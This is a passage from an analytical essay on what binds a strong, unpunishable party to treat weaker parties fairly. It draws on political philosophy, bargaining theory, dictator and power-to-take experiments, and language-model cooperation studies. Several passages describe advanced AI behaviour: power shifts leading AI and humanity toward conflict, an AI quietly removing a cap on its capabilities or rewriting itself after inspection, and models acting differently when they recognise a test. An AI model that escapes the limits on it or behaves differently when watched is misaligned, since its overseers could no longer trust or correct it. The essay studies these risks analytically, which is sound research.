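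But the active recipients would have to punish the agent for how it treated the inactive. It could offer them 55 per cent of each good instead of half if they ignored that treatment. It would then average about 0.77, compared with 0.71 from sharing with everyone, and the active would be better off too. If nobody can destroy its goods, it can keep all of them and get 1 in every round. Vanderschraaf's result doesn't extend to an unpunishable agent, which doesn't need the insurance or fear the punishment that enforces the scheme.

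### Whether a generous share is enough

Suppose a strong party could seize 80 of the 100 but, out of kindness, shares it equally every year. Rawls could hardly object to the division, but the weak party keeps its 50 only as long as the strong party doesn't change its mind.

Republican philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, object to this arrangement even if the strong party never changes its mind. ("Republican" refers here to the Roman idea of a free citizen, not to a political party.) On their view, one person dominates another by having arbitrary power over them, even without using it, so a slave with a gentle master is better off than one with a cruel master but no more free.

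Lovett (2025), in *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, defends the related view that unequal power itself makes a relationship unequal. In one case, a patient will die without a drug that only one doctor can make, and the doctor will supply it only if the patient becomes his servant. The patient would also die if the doctor didn't exist, so the doctor hasn't worsened the patient's position, and Gauthier's proviso doesn't apply. Lovett still thinks the doctor has the kind of power over the patient that a master has. If that is right, a strong party can dominate a weak one through its power to withhold things as well as its power to take them.

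Lovett rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that unequal relationships consist in attitudes such as contempt. He gives the example of a kidnapper whose victims openly despise him but obey him because he has a gun. Their low opinion of him doesn't make them his equals. By the same reasoning, a strong party that sincerely respected the weak would still not be their equal.

Another philosopher, Daniel Viehoff, holds that unequal power is objectionable only when it lacks the right justification, which must appeal to the rights and welfare of those with less power. Lovett answers with the case of a competent and benevolent dictator whom the people put in office because he governs better than they would. Lovett thinks they are still subordinate to him. This case may be troubling partly because the dictator could change, and the people's complaint would be weaker if it were certain that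 he never would. But they would still have no say in decisions that a free people could make for themselves, which was Kant's objection to fatherly government.

Lovett allows some exceptions. Parents have great power over young children without wronging them, because children can't yet reason well about their own ends. A strong party much cleverer than ordinary adults couldn't use this excuse with them, because on Lovett's account the strength of a person's claim depends on how well that person can reason, not on whether someone else reasons better. People can also waive the claim, as patients do when they see a doctor, provided they have decent alternatives and can withdraw their consent later. The weak could not safely waive their claim if the strong agent were free to ignore them when they withdrew consent.

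Lovett concludes that only full equality of wealth would solve the problem, because anyone with more money can pay others to do things. Lovett also concludes that it can be worth reducing the wealth of the rich even if nobody else gets any of it, and counts a gift for persuasion as objectionable if it is great enough. Many people will think this view stretches the idea of subordination too far, since being slightly richer than a neighbour doesn't make someone the neighbour's master. The case for the view is much stronger when one party can take everything another has.

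A concern for equal relationships also affects what a fair share should consist of. Lister, following Elizabeth Anderson, argues that society owes disabled people the services they need to take part in social life, because without them they would constantly depend on particular individuals. The weak party with 50 units is likewise in a better position if it controls its own tools and could live without the strong party than if it receives the same amount as an allowance.

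An unpunishable agent can't make the relationship equal just by giving more away. Lovett points out that people have less power over others when they would suffer for using it. This is why elected representatives have less power over citizens than they seem to, and why a physically strong neighbour is no threat where the police would arrest him. To make the relationship equal, the agent would have to accept similar limits, and it would then no longer be unpunishable.

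## What holds a strong party to an agreement nobody can enforce

An agent that wants to benefit from the trust of weaker parties must make them a promise it will keep even when breaking it would be to its advantage. Theories of how to divide the gains from cooperation mostly take such promises for granted. Cooperative game theory assumes that coalitions have some mechanism for enforcing agreements (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*), but no such mechanism works on an agent that cannot be punished.

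### Deriving the terms from self-interested play

In 1953 Nash began what is now called the Nash programme, an attempt to connect cooperative game theory with the theory of self-interested play. Researchers describe a bargaining procedure move by move and show that selfish players who follow it reach the division that a set of axioms selects. Serrano's survey of this work lists procedures that lead to Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the Shapley value, the nucleolus and the core.

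The two parties can produce 100 together, but the strong one could instead seize 80 and leave the other with nothing. Suppose they take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance that talks collapse and the strong party seizes its 80. Each will accept an offer that is at least as good as waiting to make its own. The party that proposes first then gets about 10.5 of the surplus of 20, and the other gets about 9.5. As the chance of collapse shrinks, both gains approach 10, so the totals approach Nash's solution of 90 for the strong party and 10 for the other.

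This explains why a selfish party would sign the agreement, but not why it would carry it out. The game ends when a player accepts an offer, and the players then receive what they agreed. Serrano remarks that non-cooperative games also assume binding agreements. If the two parties produce the 100 before sharing it, a party strong enough to seize the tools can probably seize the product too.

### A promise that becomes worthless

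Promises are especially hard to trust when power is shifting. Suppose two parties have 100 to divide today and another 100 tomorrow. They are equally strong today, but tomorrow one of them will be able to take 90 whatever the other does. That party promises to share equally on both days. Both know it will gain 40 by breaking the promise and nobody will be able to punish it. The other party therefore expects 50 today and 10 tomorrow, a total of 60 instead of 100. Even a sincere promise gives the other party no assurance if the rising party will do whatever benefits it most tomorrow.

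The declining party might prefer to fight while it still can. Suppose each side loses 20 by fighting today, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner gets everything on both days. Fighting is worth 100 − 20, or 80, which is more than 60. The rising party can avoid the fight by handing over 70 today, since the declining party will then get 80 in all. But if there is a third day like the second, fighting is worth 150 − 20, or 130. Even if the declining party received the whole 100 today, it would get only 120 in all, so it fights, although both would do better with 150 each.

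Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, works out the general case for two states that bargain over the same stake in every period. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its chance from the next period on, and c the cost of war to the declining state, as a multiple of one period's stake. With δ as the discount factor, the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

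If p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.9 and δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.31. If the declining state would lose a full period's stake by going to war, the right side is only 0.01, so the state attacks. With the same odds and a discount factor below 5/9, it would never attack. Patience helps sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes war more likely, because a patient state cares more about the bad bargains to come.

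Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, rather than a later attack. This fear can lead it to war even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or intentions. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to demand more. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

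*War as a Commitment Problem* traces several kinds of war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such shifts between people and AI systems, because AI capabilities may jump suddenly and AI systems may help improve themselves. People would then have little reason to trust a bargain made today. Some of the things the two sides might bargain over, such as an off-switch or a right to self-improvement, would also shift power between them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states, and warns that a state might attack a rival about to build a superintelligence.

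Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. Models of war don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the ants can't inflict serious losses on them. The commitment problem therefore matters most before an agent becomes too powerful to punish, while others can still refuse to let it grow stronger. During that period, the agent has a selfish reason to look for a way to bind itself.

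### Giving up discretion

A ruler can make promises more believable by giving others power over whether the ruler keeps them. The best-known example is England after the revolution of 1688. In 1672 Charles II had suspended repayments to many of the Crown's creditors, who could do little about it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the settlement after 1688 solved this problem by giving Parliament much more control over taxes and spending. Lenders had influence in Parliament, so the Crown could no longer easily default on them. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697.

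Later research casts doubt on how much the new constitution achieved by itself. Gregory Clark (1996) found no sign in the returns on land and other private assets that investors thought property had become safer after 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades and rose during wars. Lenders evidently lent more, but they seem to have taken a long time to regard the debt as safe.

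Even on North and Weingast's account, the Crown kept its promises because others could stop it from breaking them. Parliament controlled money the king needed, and James II's recent overthrow had shown that a king could be removed. This method therefore requires a strong party that wants investment badly enough to make itself punishable, and someone else able to hold the power it gives up. A king who could still dissolve Parliament at will and collect taxes without it would not have given up any power.

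### Letting others read the decision rule

Computer programs could in principle also commit themselves by letting others see how they will decide. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

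That equilibrium is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single character would defect against each other. Researchers have designed more robust ones, including some in which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. A simpler program cooperates 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation cooperates without simulating further. The others copy that choice, so both programs cooperate.

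With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program that always defects against this one gets 5 in 1 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04 instead of 3. A strong player who gets 2.5 from mutual defection would average about 2.53 by always defecting, which is still less than 3, so it should also cooperate. In the repeated game, the same player needed a discount factor of at least 0.8. Here it needs no patience, because the other program responds to its defection in the same round. But a player who gets 3 from mutual defection averages 3.02 by defecting and has no reason to submit a cooperative program.

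The method also requires that the program being inspected is the one that will act, and that its owner can't replace it afterwards. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that advanced AI systems might let others inspect copies of them, or build a successor that is bound to keep a treaty. Weak inspectors might struggle to tell a true copy from a fake one, and even a true copy reveals little about what the original will do if the original can later rewrite itself.

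The ability to commit isn't always good for the weak, because a strong agent that could bind itself to share equally could also bind itself to carry out a threat. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, calls this ability a key factor in many kinds of bargaining, from trade to war.

### Agreeing before the gap opens

A rising party can also limit its future strength instead of promising not to use it. Fearon points out that this may benefit the rising party, because the others then have less reason to attack. In the three-day example, suppose it agrees to a limit that leaves the declining party sure of 40 on each later day. With an equal split today, the declining party gets 50 + 40 + 40, or 130, as much as it would get by fighting. The rising party gets 170, compared with 130 from a fight. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way. States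 that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a gradual version, in which players take turns giving up options. Each verifies the other's last step before taking its own, and the steps must be small enough that nobody gains by stopping halfway. Such a schedule doesn't always exist. For AI, Goldstein proposes capping increases in capabilities, measuring them better, and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions.

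The parties must agree on the limit before one of them becomes dominant. The rising party in the example accepts a limit because its rival can still fight it on even terms. If it could already take 90, the rival could not make that threat, and the rising party would have no reason to accept the limit. The limit must also be hard to undo. An agent that agreed not to build weapons but kept the factory would only have postponed the problem, and a cap on capabilities would fail in the same way if an AI system could quietly remove it.

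### Refusing insulting offers

If the strong party hasn't bound itself, the weak may still be able to refuse to deal with it. In *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers*, Athanasiou, London and Zollman describe a plumber who usually charges $50 an hour and has no work today. A rich neighbour who knows this offers $6 an hour to move a sink. The plumber would rather work than watch television, and would privately accept $25, but finds $6 demeaning and turns it down.

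Their model is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects, in which case both get nothing. A responder they call Hobbesian cares only about money and accepts any offer. A Kantian responder treats any share below some threshold r as an insult to her dignity and rejects it. The proposer cares only about money and knows that a fraction a of responders are Kantian, but doesn't know which type it faces.

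A proposer that offers r, the least a Kantian will accept, keeps 1 − r for certain. If it offers nothing, it keeps everything, but only when the responder is Hobbesian, so it averages 1 − a, where a is the share of responders who are Kantian. It therefore offers r whenever a is at least r. Suppose Kantians insist on 30 out of 100. If 40 per cent of responders are Kantian, the proposer can have 70 for certain or an average of 60, so it offers 30. If only 20 per cent are Kantian, offering nothing averages 80, so it offers nothing.

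When there are enough Kantians, the Hobbesians get 30 as well, without refusing anything. They can't get this by pretending to be Kantians, because a Hobbesian does better to accept a low offer once it is made, and the proposer knows this. So a selfish person who usually receives offers rather than making them has reason to want other people to be sincere Kantians. If the same two players meet twice, a Hobbesian has reason to act like a Kantian in the first round, and may refuse a low offer to keep the proposer unsure of their type. A Kantian share of 9 per cent is then enough to get 30 in the first round, though not in the second.

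One objection is that selfish people also make offers, and lose when others insist on better ones. Athanasiou and colleagues answer that very poor people are almost always responders when much is at stake. They add that a Hobbesian community would vote for a law against insulting offers, even if the authorities could check only some deals. By the same calculation, checking 30 per cent of deals would secure 30 for everyone. This is a good argument for minimum standards where the stronger side still wants to deal. It is weaker if the stronger side can deal elsewhere, and it gives the strong no reason to become Kantians.

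### Refusing often enough to make unfairness unprofitable

People can sincerely disagree about what is fair, and a party that refuses anything less than what it considers fair may lose many useful deals. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up with less than a fair one would have given it. Suppose a fair deal would give each side 12 and no deal would give each 8. A party following this rule would refuse a deal that gave it 9 and the other side 14, but could accept one that gave it 10 and the other side 11. The other side would then get 1 less than it would from the fair deal, so nobody gains by exaggerating what they are owed.

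One way to apply the principle is to refuse unfair offers at random. Suppose a responder thinks an equal split of 100 is fair, but the proposer offers 10 and keeps 90. If the responder accepts with probability q, the proposer expects 90q, which is less than the 50 from an equal split when q is below 5/9. By accepting 55 per cent of the time, the responder leaves the proposer with 49.5 on average and gets 5.5 itself. It can accept more often when the offer is closer to equal. If the proposer offers 40 and keeps 60, the responder can accept 82 per cent of the time, which gives the proposer 49.2 on average and the responder 32.8.

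The rule works because a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. The next table shows what happens when the proposer can take something anyway.

| What the proposer gets after a refusal | Its average from offering 90–10, if the responder accepts 55% of the time | Its payoff from offering an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 80 | 85.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 50 |

If 100 is being divided, a proposer that can take 80 without agreement does better by offering a 90–10 split than an even one, even if the responder always refuses. Refusal can still protect part of the remaining 20. If the responder would settle for 15 and accepts 90–10 less than half the time, the proposer expects less than the 85 it would get by offering 15. But a proposer that can take 90 loses nothing when the responder refuses, and the responder loses the 10 it was offered. The proposal itself includes a warning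 that the rule must allow for the other side's alternatives.

Refusal is therefore most useful to the weak when the strong party wants something they haven't yet produced, as in Thompson's case of payment in advance. Even then, the weak must be able to go through with refusing. A responder that wants only money will be tempted to accept 10 once the offer is made. Similarly, Fearon's declining state would keep its bargaining power if it could commit to fighting later, but it will give in when the time comes. Caring about dignity removes that temptation, and a program that others can read could do the same for an agent without a sense of dignity.

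### What contracts leave out

Even where courts can punish everybody, a contract can't specify what to do in every situation. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, treat a contract as a set of rules that can distinguish some situations but not others. If the best action differs between two situations that the rules don't distinguish, any single rule will be wrong in at least one of them. In their main example, two firms use AI agents to develop software together. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but not from making little effort if nobody can observe effort.

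Where gaps in contracts matter, selfish agents provably do worse on average than they could together, whatever contract they sign. The proof assumes that in some situations no available contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium, and the loss follows almost directly from this assumption. The result's importance therefore depends on how common those situations are. Hidden effort and unforeseen events are common enough in ordinary business to make the assumption reasonable.

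Their remedy is to build agents that care about others. Each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of everyone. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, such an agent values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 + 6λ and exploiting it at 5 + 5λ, so it cooperates when λ is at least 2. As long as the weak party cooperates, the agent's payoff from mutual defection doesn't affect this choice, whereas in Gauthier's theory and in some forms of universalisation a stronger fallback weakens the motive to cooperate.

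Concern for total welfare doesn't guarantee fair treatment, though. Like averaging over positions, it favours exploitation whenever the strong agent gains more than the weak one loses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising total welfare can be unfair, and their experiments avoid the problem by using games in which the outcome with the highest total is also fair.

In one experiment, five language models played prisoner's dilemmas with a hidden choice of effort. Under contracts enforced by a computer program, models told to maximise their own payoff scored about 39 per cent on a measure of joint efficiency. Models told to maximise the group's payoff scored almost 100 per cent, and those given neither instruction scored 87 per cent. The gap between the first two groups was 60 percentage points when effort was hidden but only 16 when the contract could cover everything, a difference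 small enough to be due to chance. This fits the theory, but we learn more from the experiment about what contracts miss than about how to make an agent care, because the models that cared about the group were following an instruction.

Huang and colleagues also warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and that a single defector can cause cooperation to collapse. They therefore want ways to certify that an agent is prosocial. A contract with an unpunishable agent would have gaps, and nobody could enforce the clauses it did contain. The weak would have to rely entirely on the agent's concern for them, and they would need to check that concern while they could still prevent the agent from becoming so powerful.

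## How people and language models behave when they cannot be punished

If the weak must rely on a strong agent's concern for them, it matters how much concern real agents show when nothing forces them to. Economists have studied this in people by taking away one side's power to punish in simple games. Researchers now run similar games with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### Taking away the right to refuse

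In the ultimatum game, the second player can punish a low offer by refusing it. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse, so the first player decides how to divide the money. If people made generous offers only because they feared refusal, they would give nothing in the dictator game.

Most dictators give something, but less than people offer in ultimatum games. A 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found that ultimatum offers average about 40 per cent of the money and that responders refuse about 16 per cent of them. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments in which recipients could not refuse. Dictators gave 28 per cent on average, and 64 per cent of them gave something. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments differ in other ways, but it suggests that well over half of what people offer doesn't depend on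 the fear of refusal.

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both the ultimatum game and the dictator game in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*. When they paid the players, the results of the two games differed significantly, so a taste for fairness alone couldn't explain the ultimatum offers. Among dictators with $10 to divide, 79 per cent gave something, 20 per cent gave half, and the most common gift was $3.

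Another experiment seems to show much less kindness. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes how Bolton and Zwick had people choose between splitting $4 equally with a second player and taking a larger share, which ranged from $2.20 to $3.80. In one version, the second player could refuse the split, which left both players with nothing. In the other, called the impunity game, a second player who refused lost only their own share. Over the last five of ten rounds, the first player took the larger share and the second accepted it in 30 per cent of games in the first version and 100 per cent of impunity games.

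Bolton and colleagues explain the contrast with a further finding, that dictators decide how much to give out of the whole session's money rather than game by game. The unequal splits in the impunity game already gave the second players a quarter of the money on average, which is close to what dictators usually give, so the first players may have felt they had given enough.

### Anonymity and entitlement

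Dictators may also give because the experimenter is watching. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) tried to remove this influence. Each dictator privately opened an envelope that held ten $1 notes and ten slips of paper, left any ten items in it for the recipient, and dropped it into a common box, so nobody could tell who had left what. Two-thirds of the dictators left no money, and fewer than 6 per cent left half.

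In another treatment, players earned the dictator's role by doing best in a current-affairs quiz. The experimenters could observe how much these dictators gave, yet their giving wasn't clearly different from that of anonymous dictators. An agent that believes it has earned its position may therefore feel less obliged to share, which is worrying because powerful agents often believe this.

The evidence on anonymity is mixed. Bolton and colleagues found that hiding dictators' choices from the experimenter made no difference to how much they gave, and they attribute the variation between studies to differences in the written instructions. Dictators also seem to give more when they know something about the recipient. In experiments by Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey (1999), dictators could identify the recipients, who could tell them a little about themselves. The average gift rose to 52 per cent,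 and about 40 per cent of dictators gave more than half.

These results are hard to explain if people have a fixed amount of concern for others. The same kind of player, with the same power, may give nothing or more than half depending on how the experimenter presents the situation. A strong agent that deals from a distance with a large, anonymous group of weaker parties is in a situation more like Hoffman's than Bohnet and Frey's.

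Most dictator games also don't let the dictator take what the other player already has, which a strong agent could usually do. Some experimenters have added this option. Engel reported that it had no significant effect on giving, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann (2014) re-analysed the data and found that it reduced giving substantially. Some dictators may give a little because giving nothing is the meanest choice the game allows, and giving nothing looks less mean when they could take money instead.

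### The power to take

*The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (Bosman and van Winden, 2000) studied taking on its own. Its 78 participants, nearly all students in Amsterdam, spent half an hour earning money in a computer task, and most earned 15 guilders, about $7.50. The experimenters then paired them at random. In each pair, one player, the taker, chose what percentage of the other's earnings to take. The other, the responder, could destroy any part of their own earnings before the transfer, but none of the taker's. Responders could at most leave the taker with no gain, the same sanction Leeson's villagers had when they left rubber in the forest.

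On average, the takers chose to take 58.5 per cent. Only three of the 39 took nothing. The next table groups the pairs by how much the taker tried to take, using Bosman and van Winden's published individual results.

| Share the taker chose | Pairs | Responders who destroyed earnings | Taker's average gain, in guilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 25–60% | 11 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 65–67% | 6 | 0 | 9.8 |
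| 70% | 11 | 3 | 8.2 |
| 75–100% | 8 | 5 | 4.6 |

No responder destroyed anything when the taker chose less than 70 per cent. Above that, responders were much more likely to retaliate, and seven of the eight who retaliated destroyed all or nearly all of their earnings. The takers who did best took about two-thirds. The groups are small, but responders seem to have made extreme greed unprofitable while still letting takers profit from taking well over half. If responders had been unable to destroy their earnings, a taker's gain would have risen steadily with the share it took.

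The takers were less generous than typical dictators. If nobody had destroyed anything, the average responder would have kept about 6 of the pair's 30 guilders, or a fifth, although both players had worked for their money. A neutral description of the game and a procedure that hid each player's choices from the experimenters may have made taking easier.

One objection is that people might behave differently when more is at stake. *Emotion at Stake* (Bosman, Hennig-Schmidt and van Winden, 2016) reports a version run in Chengdu, China, in 2002, with 36 pairs at each of two levels of stakes. At the higher level, each player had 300 yuan, more than a month's income in the surrounding countryside. Takers chose 69 per cent on average at that level, compared with 59 per cent when each player had 30 yuan. The researchers found no evidence of a real difference, but with so few pairs they could easily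 have missed one. With higher stakes, responders were less likely to destroy money when the taker chose less than 80 per cent, and more likely to when the taker chose more.

Other evidence suggests that large stakes make people less generous and less likely to resist. Bosman and colleagues cite an ultimatum experiment in India, by Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011), in which the largest sums slightly exceeded participants' yearly earnings. Proposers offered a smaller share of these sums than of the smallest ones, and responders rejected offers less often. An agent deciding whether to share a country's resources would face a far greater temptation than these players did.

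### Groups with one strong punisher

A strong party can also use its power to make others cooperate. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) studies a public-goods game in which four players contribute to a common fund, see what everyone gave, and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some groups, one player's punishments did more damage than those of the other three.

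Nikiforakis and colleagues saw reasons why unequal power to punish might either raise or lower cooperation. A strong player might punish free riders alone, without waiting for others to share the cost. But a strong player also had less to fear from the others, and so might stop contributing and lead them to do the same. They compared four unequal arrangements with two equal ones, controlling for the average power of punishment.

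The unequal groups cooperated as well as the equal ones. Strong players contributed about as much as the others, even though they faced a weaker threat of punishment. They punished more and still earned more. However, a 2007 draft by Nikiforakis and colleagues reported that strong players contributed less than weak ones, so the finding may depend on which groups or comparisons the analysis includes. Weak players could still punish the strong player, only less effectively, so the experiment doesn't test how a player who can't be punished behaves.

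### How much people universalise

People who share when they don't have to might care about the recipient, or might be doing what they would like anyone in their position to do. Dictator games can't separate these motives, so in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) used games with two moves and told participants that they had an equal chance of playing either role.

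In one of these games, the first player can either leave both players with 30 points each or trust the second. If trusted, the second player can either share, which gives each player 50 points, or keep 90 and leave the first player with 10. Suppose the first player is sure the second will keep the 90. Raising the payoff for sharing to 70 points each shouldn't then affect a first player who cares only about what will actually happen. But it can affect one who would share in the second role and who also asks what would happen if both players acted as they themselves would. If people become more willing to trust when this payoff rises, even though they are sure the second player won't share, they are giving some weight to universalisation.

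In the experiment, 136 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands said what they would do at every point in 18 games and what they expected others to do. The researchers then estimated the weight each person gave to universalisation, which is k in the formula for *homo moralis*. The 112 usable estimates had a median of 0.10 and an average of 0.13. When the researchers sorted people into two or three types, every type gave universalisation some weight, usually about 0.1. Allowing for people's dislike of risk roughly doubled the figure.

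Kantian reasoning seems to be common but weak. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent moved only by self-interest and universalisation must give universalisation a weight, k, of at least 0.5 to cooperate with a cooperator. People also have other motives, and a dislike of being ahead matters more. The researchers sorted people into two types. The larger, about 62 per cent, had this dislike and a k of 0.10. With the estimated weights, someone of this type would value cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and exploiting one at 2.85, and so would narrowly prefer to cooperate. The other 38 per cent disliked being behind but didn't mind being ahead, and would value exploitation at 4.6. A strong agent is nearly always ahead, so a dislike of being behind would give it no reason to refrain from exploiting others.

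In six of the games, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, the second player can exploit a partner who has already cooperated and can't respond. Only 31 per cent of second players cooperated when their partner had cooperated, and 6 per cent did when their partner had defected. Even in the game with the smallest temptation, half of the participants exploited a cooperator, gaining 5 points, worth 85 cents, and reducing the partner's payoff by 55 points.

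Some people cooperate when nobody can punish them, and a substantial number don't. It is less clear what this implies about an agent that has always been unpunishable. Bolton and colleagues suggest that dictators follow personal and social rules that limit their self-interest. People learn such rules while growing up among parents, teachers and neighbours who can punish them. The experiment removes the threat of punishment for an hour, but not the habits that the threat may have created. An agent that never lived under such threats might not have acquired these habits, and an agent that outgrew the threats might lose the habits over time. But people may also share out of sympathy, which might not depend on punishment in the same way. An experiment with ordinary adults can't separate these possibilities.

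### Language models without a threat

Researchers can put language models in many more games than they can people. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 50,000 decisions from six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

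The five recent models nearly always defected when they played each game only once, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public-goods game, where it contributed in only about a fifth of cases. In some cases it identified one action as better whatever the others did but still chose at random to stay unpredictable, so its cooperation wasn't necessarily kindness.

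Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism meant to make cooperation worthwhile. Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players met new partners each time but could see those partners' records. Under mediation, players could delegate their decision to a third party, which followed a published plan that depended on who else had delegated. Under contracts, players agreed on payments tied to particular actions. The next table shows the models' payoffs on a scale from universal defection (0 per cent) to full cooperation (100 per cent).

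| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing a partner's record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher scores became more common. This drove out the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but drove out the defectors when there was repetition, a mediator or a contract. The models usually gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating, so the mechanisms changed which choices scored well without making the models care about one another.

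An agent that cannot be punished would undermine most of these mechanisms. In all four games, everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect, and an 80 per cent chance of another round is enough to deter cheating. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each sustain cooperation that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof doesn't cover a player that does just as well when everyone defects. Payments under a contract could still persuade that player to cooperate, but only if something enforced the contract.

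On its own, the defection in single games is weak evidence of what the models value, because the researchers told every model to maximise its own points. People in a dictator game get no such instruction. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, models did much better as a group when nobody told them to be selfish. The *CoopEval* models seem to have understood and followed their instructions. Their defection does show that any concern for others they had gained from training was too weak to override an instruction to be selfish.

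### Models told to reason as Kantians

Researchers can also instruct a model to follow Kant's idea of acting as one would want everyone to act. *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a game in which AI agents share limited computing resources, and each gains by using more than is good for the group. Some agents tried to maximise their own payoffs, while others received instructions based on Kant's idea. The study found that language models could reproduce Kantian reasoning, with several qualifications, and that such reasoning might be useful where many agents share resources.

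The results depended on how the instructions described the Kantian agent. Roemer's theory has a similar problem, because the outcome depends on what the players universalise. In some cases weaker models appeared more effective than stronger ones, which gives little support to the hope that models will become more Kantian as they become more capable. The experiment tests whether a model can follow a Kantian rule when told to, not whether it would adopt one unprompted.

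The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons to doubt that such games predict how advanced AI agents will behave. Small changes in wording can alter a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. The prisoner's dilemma is so well known that models' training data probably includes many discussions of it. Current models may also cooperate because they are bad at pursuing goals, and a more competent model might not. Developers train today's models to be helpful and harmless, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of agents trained for other purposes.

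Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A model that knows researchers are studying it may expect them to retrain or restrict it if it behaves badly. If so, it isn't playing as an unpunishable agent, even if no other player in the game can hurt it. Hoffman and colleagues could hide a dictator's choice in a sealed envelope, but the people who test a model can usually read everything it writes.

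A more direct test would give one model at least as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, and let that model choose its own goal. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends studying specific properties of agents across many different tasks instead of relying on whole games. Two of the properties it lists are directly relevant to an agent that cannot be punished: whether it will accept a material loss to benefit others, and whether it keeps commitments when doing so leaves it worse off. The foundation also wants researchers to track how such properties change as models become better at pursuing goals and harder to exploit.
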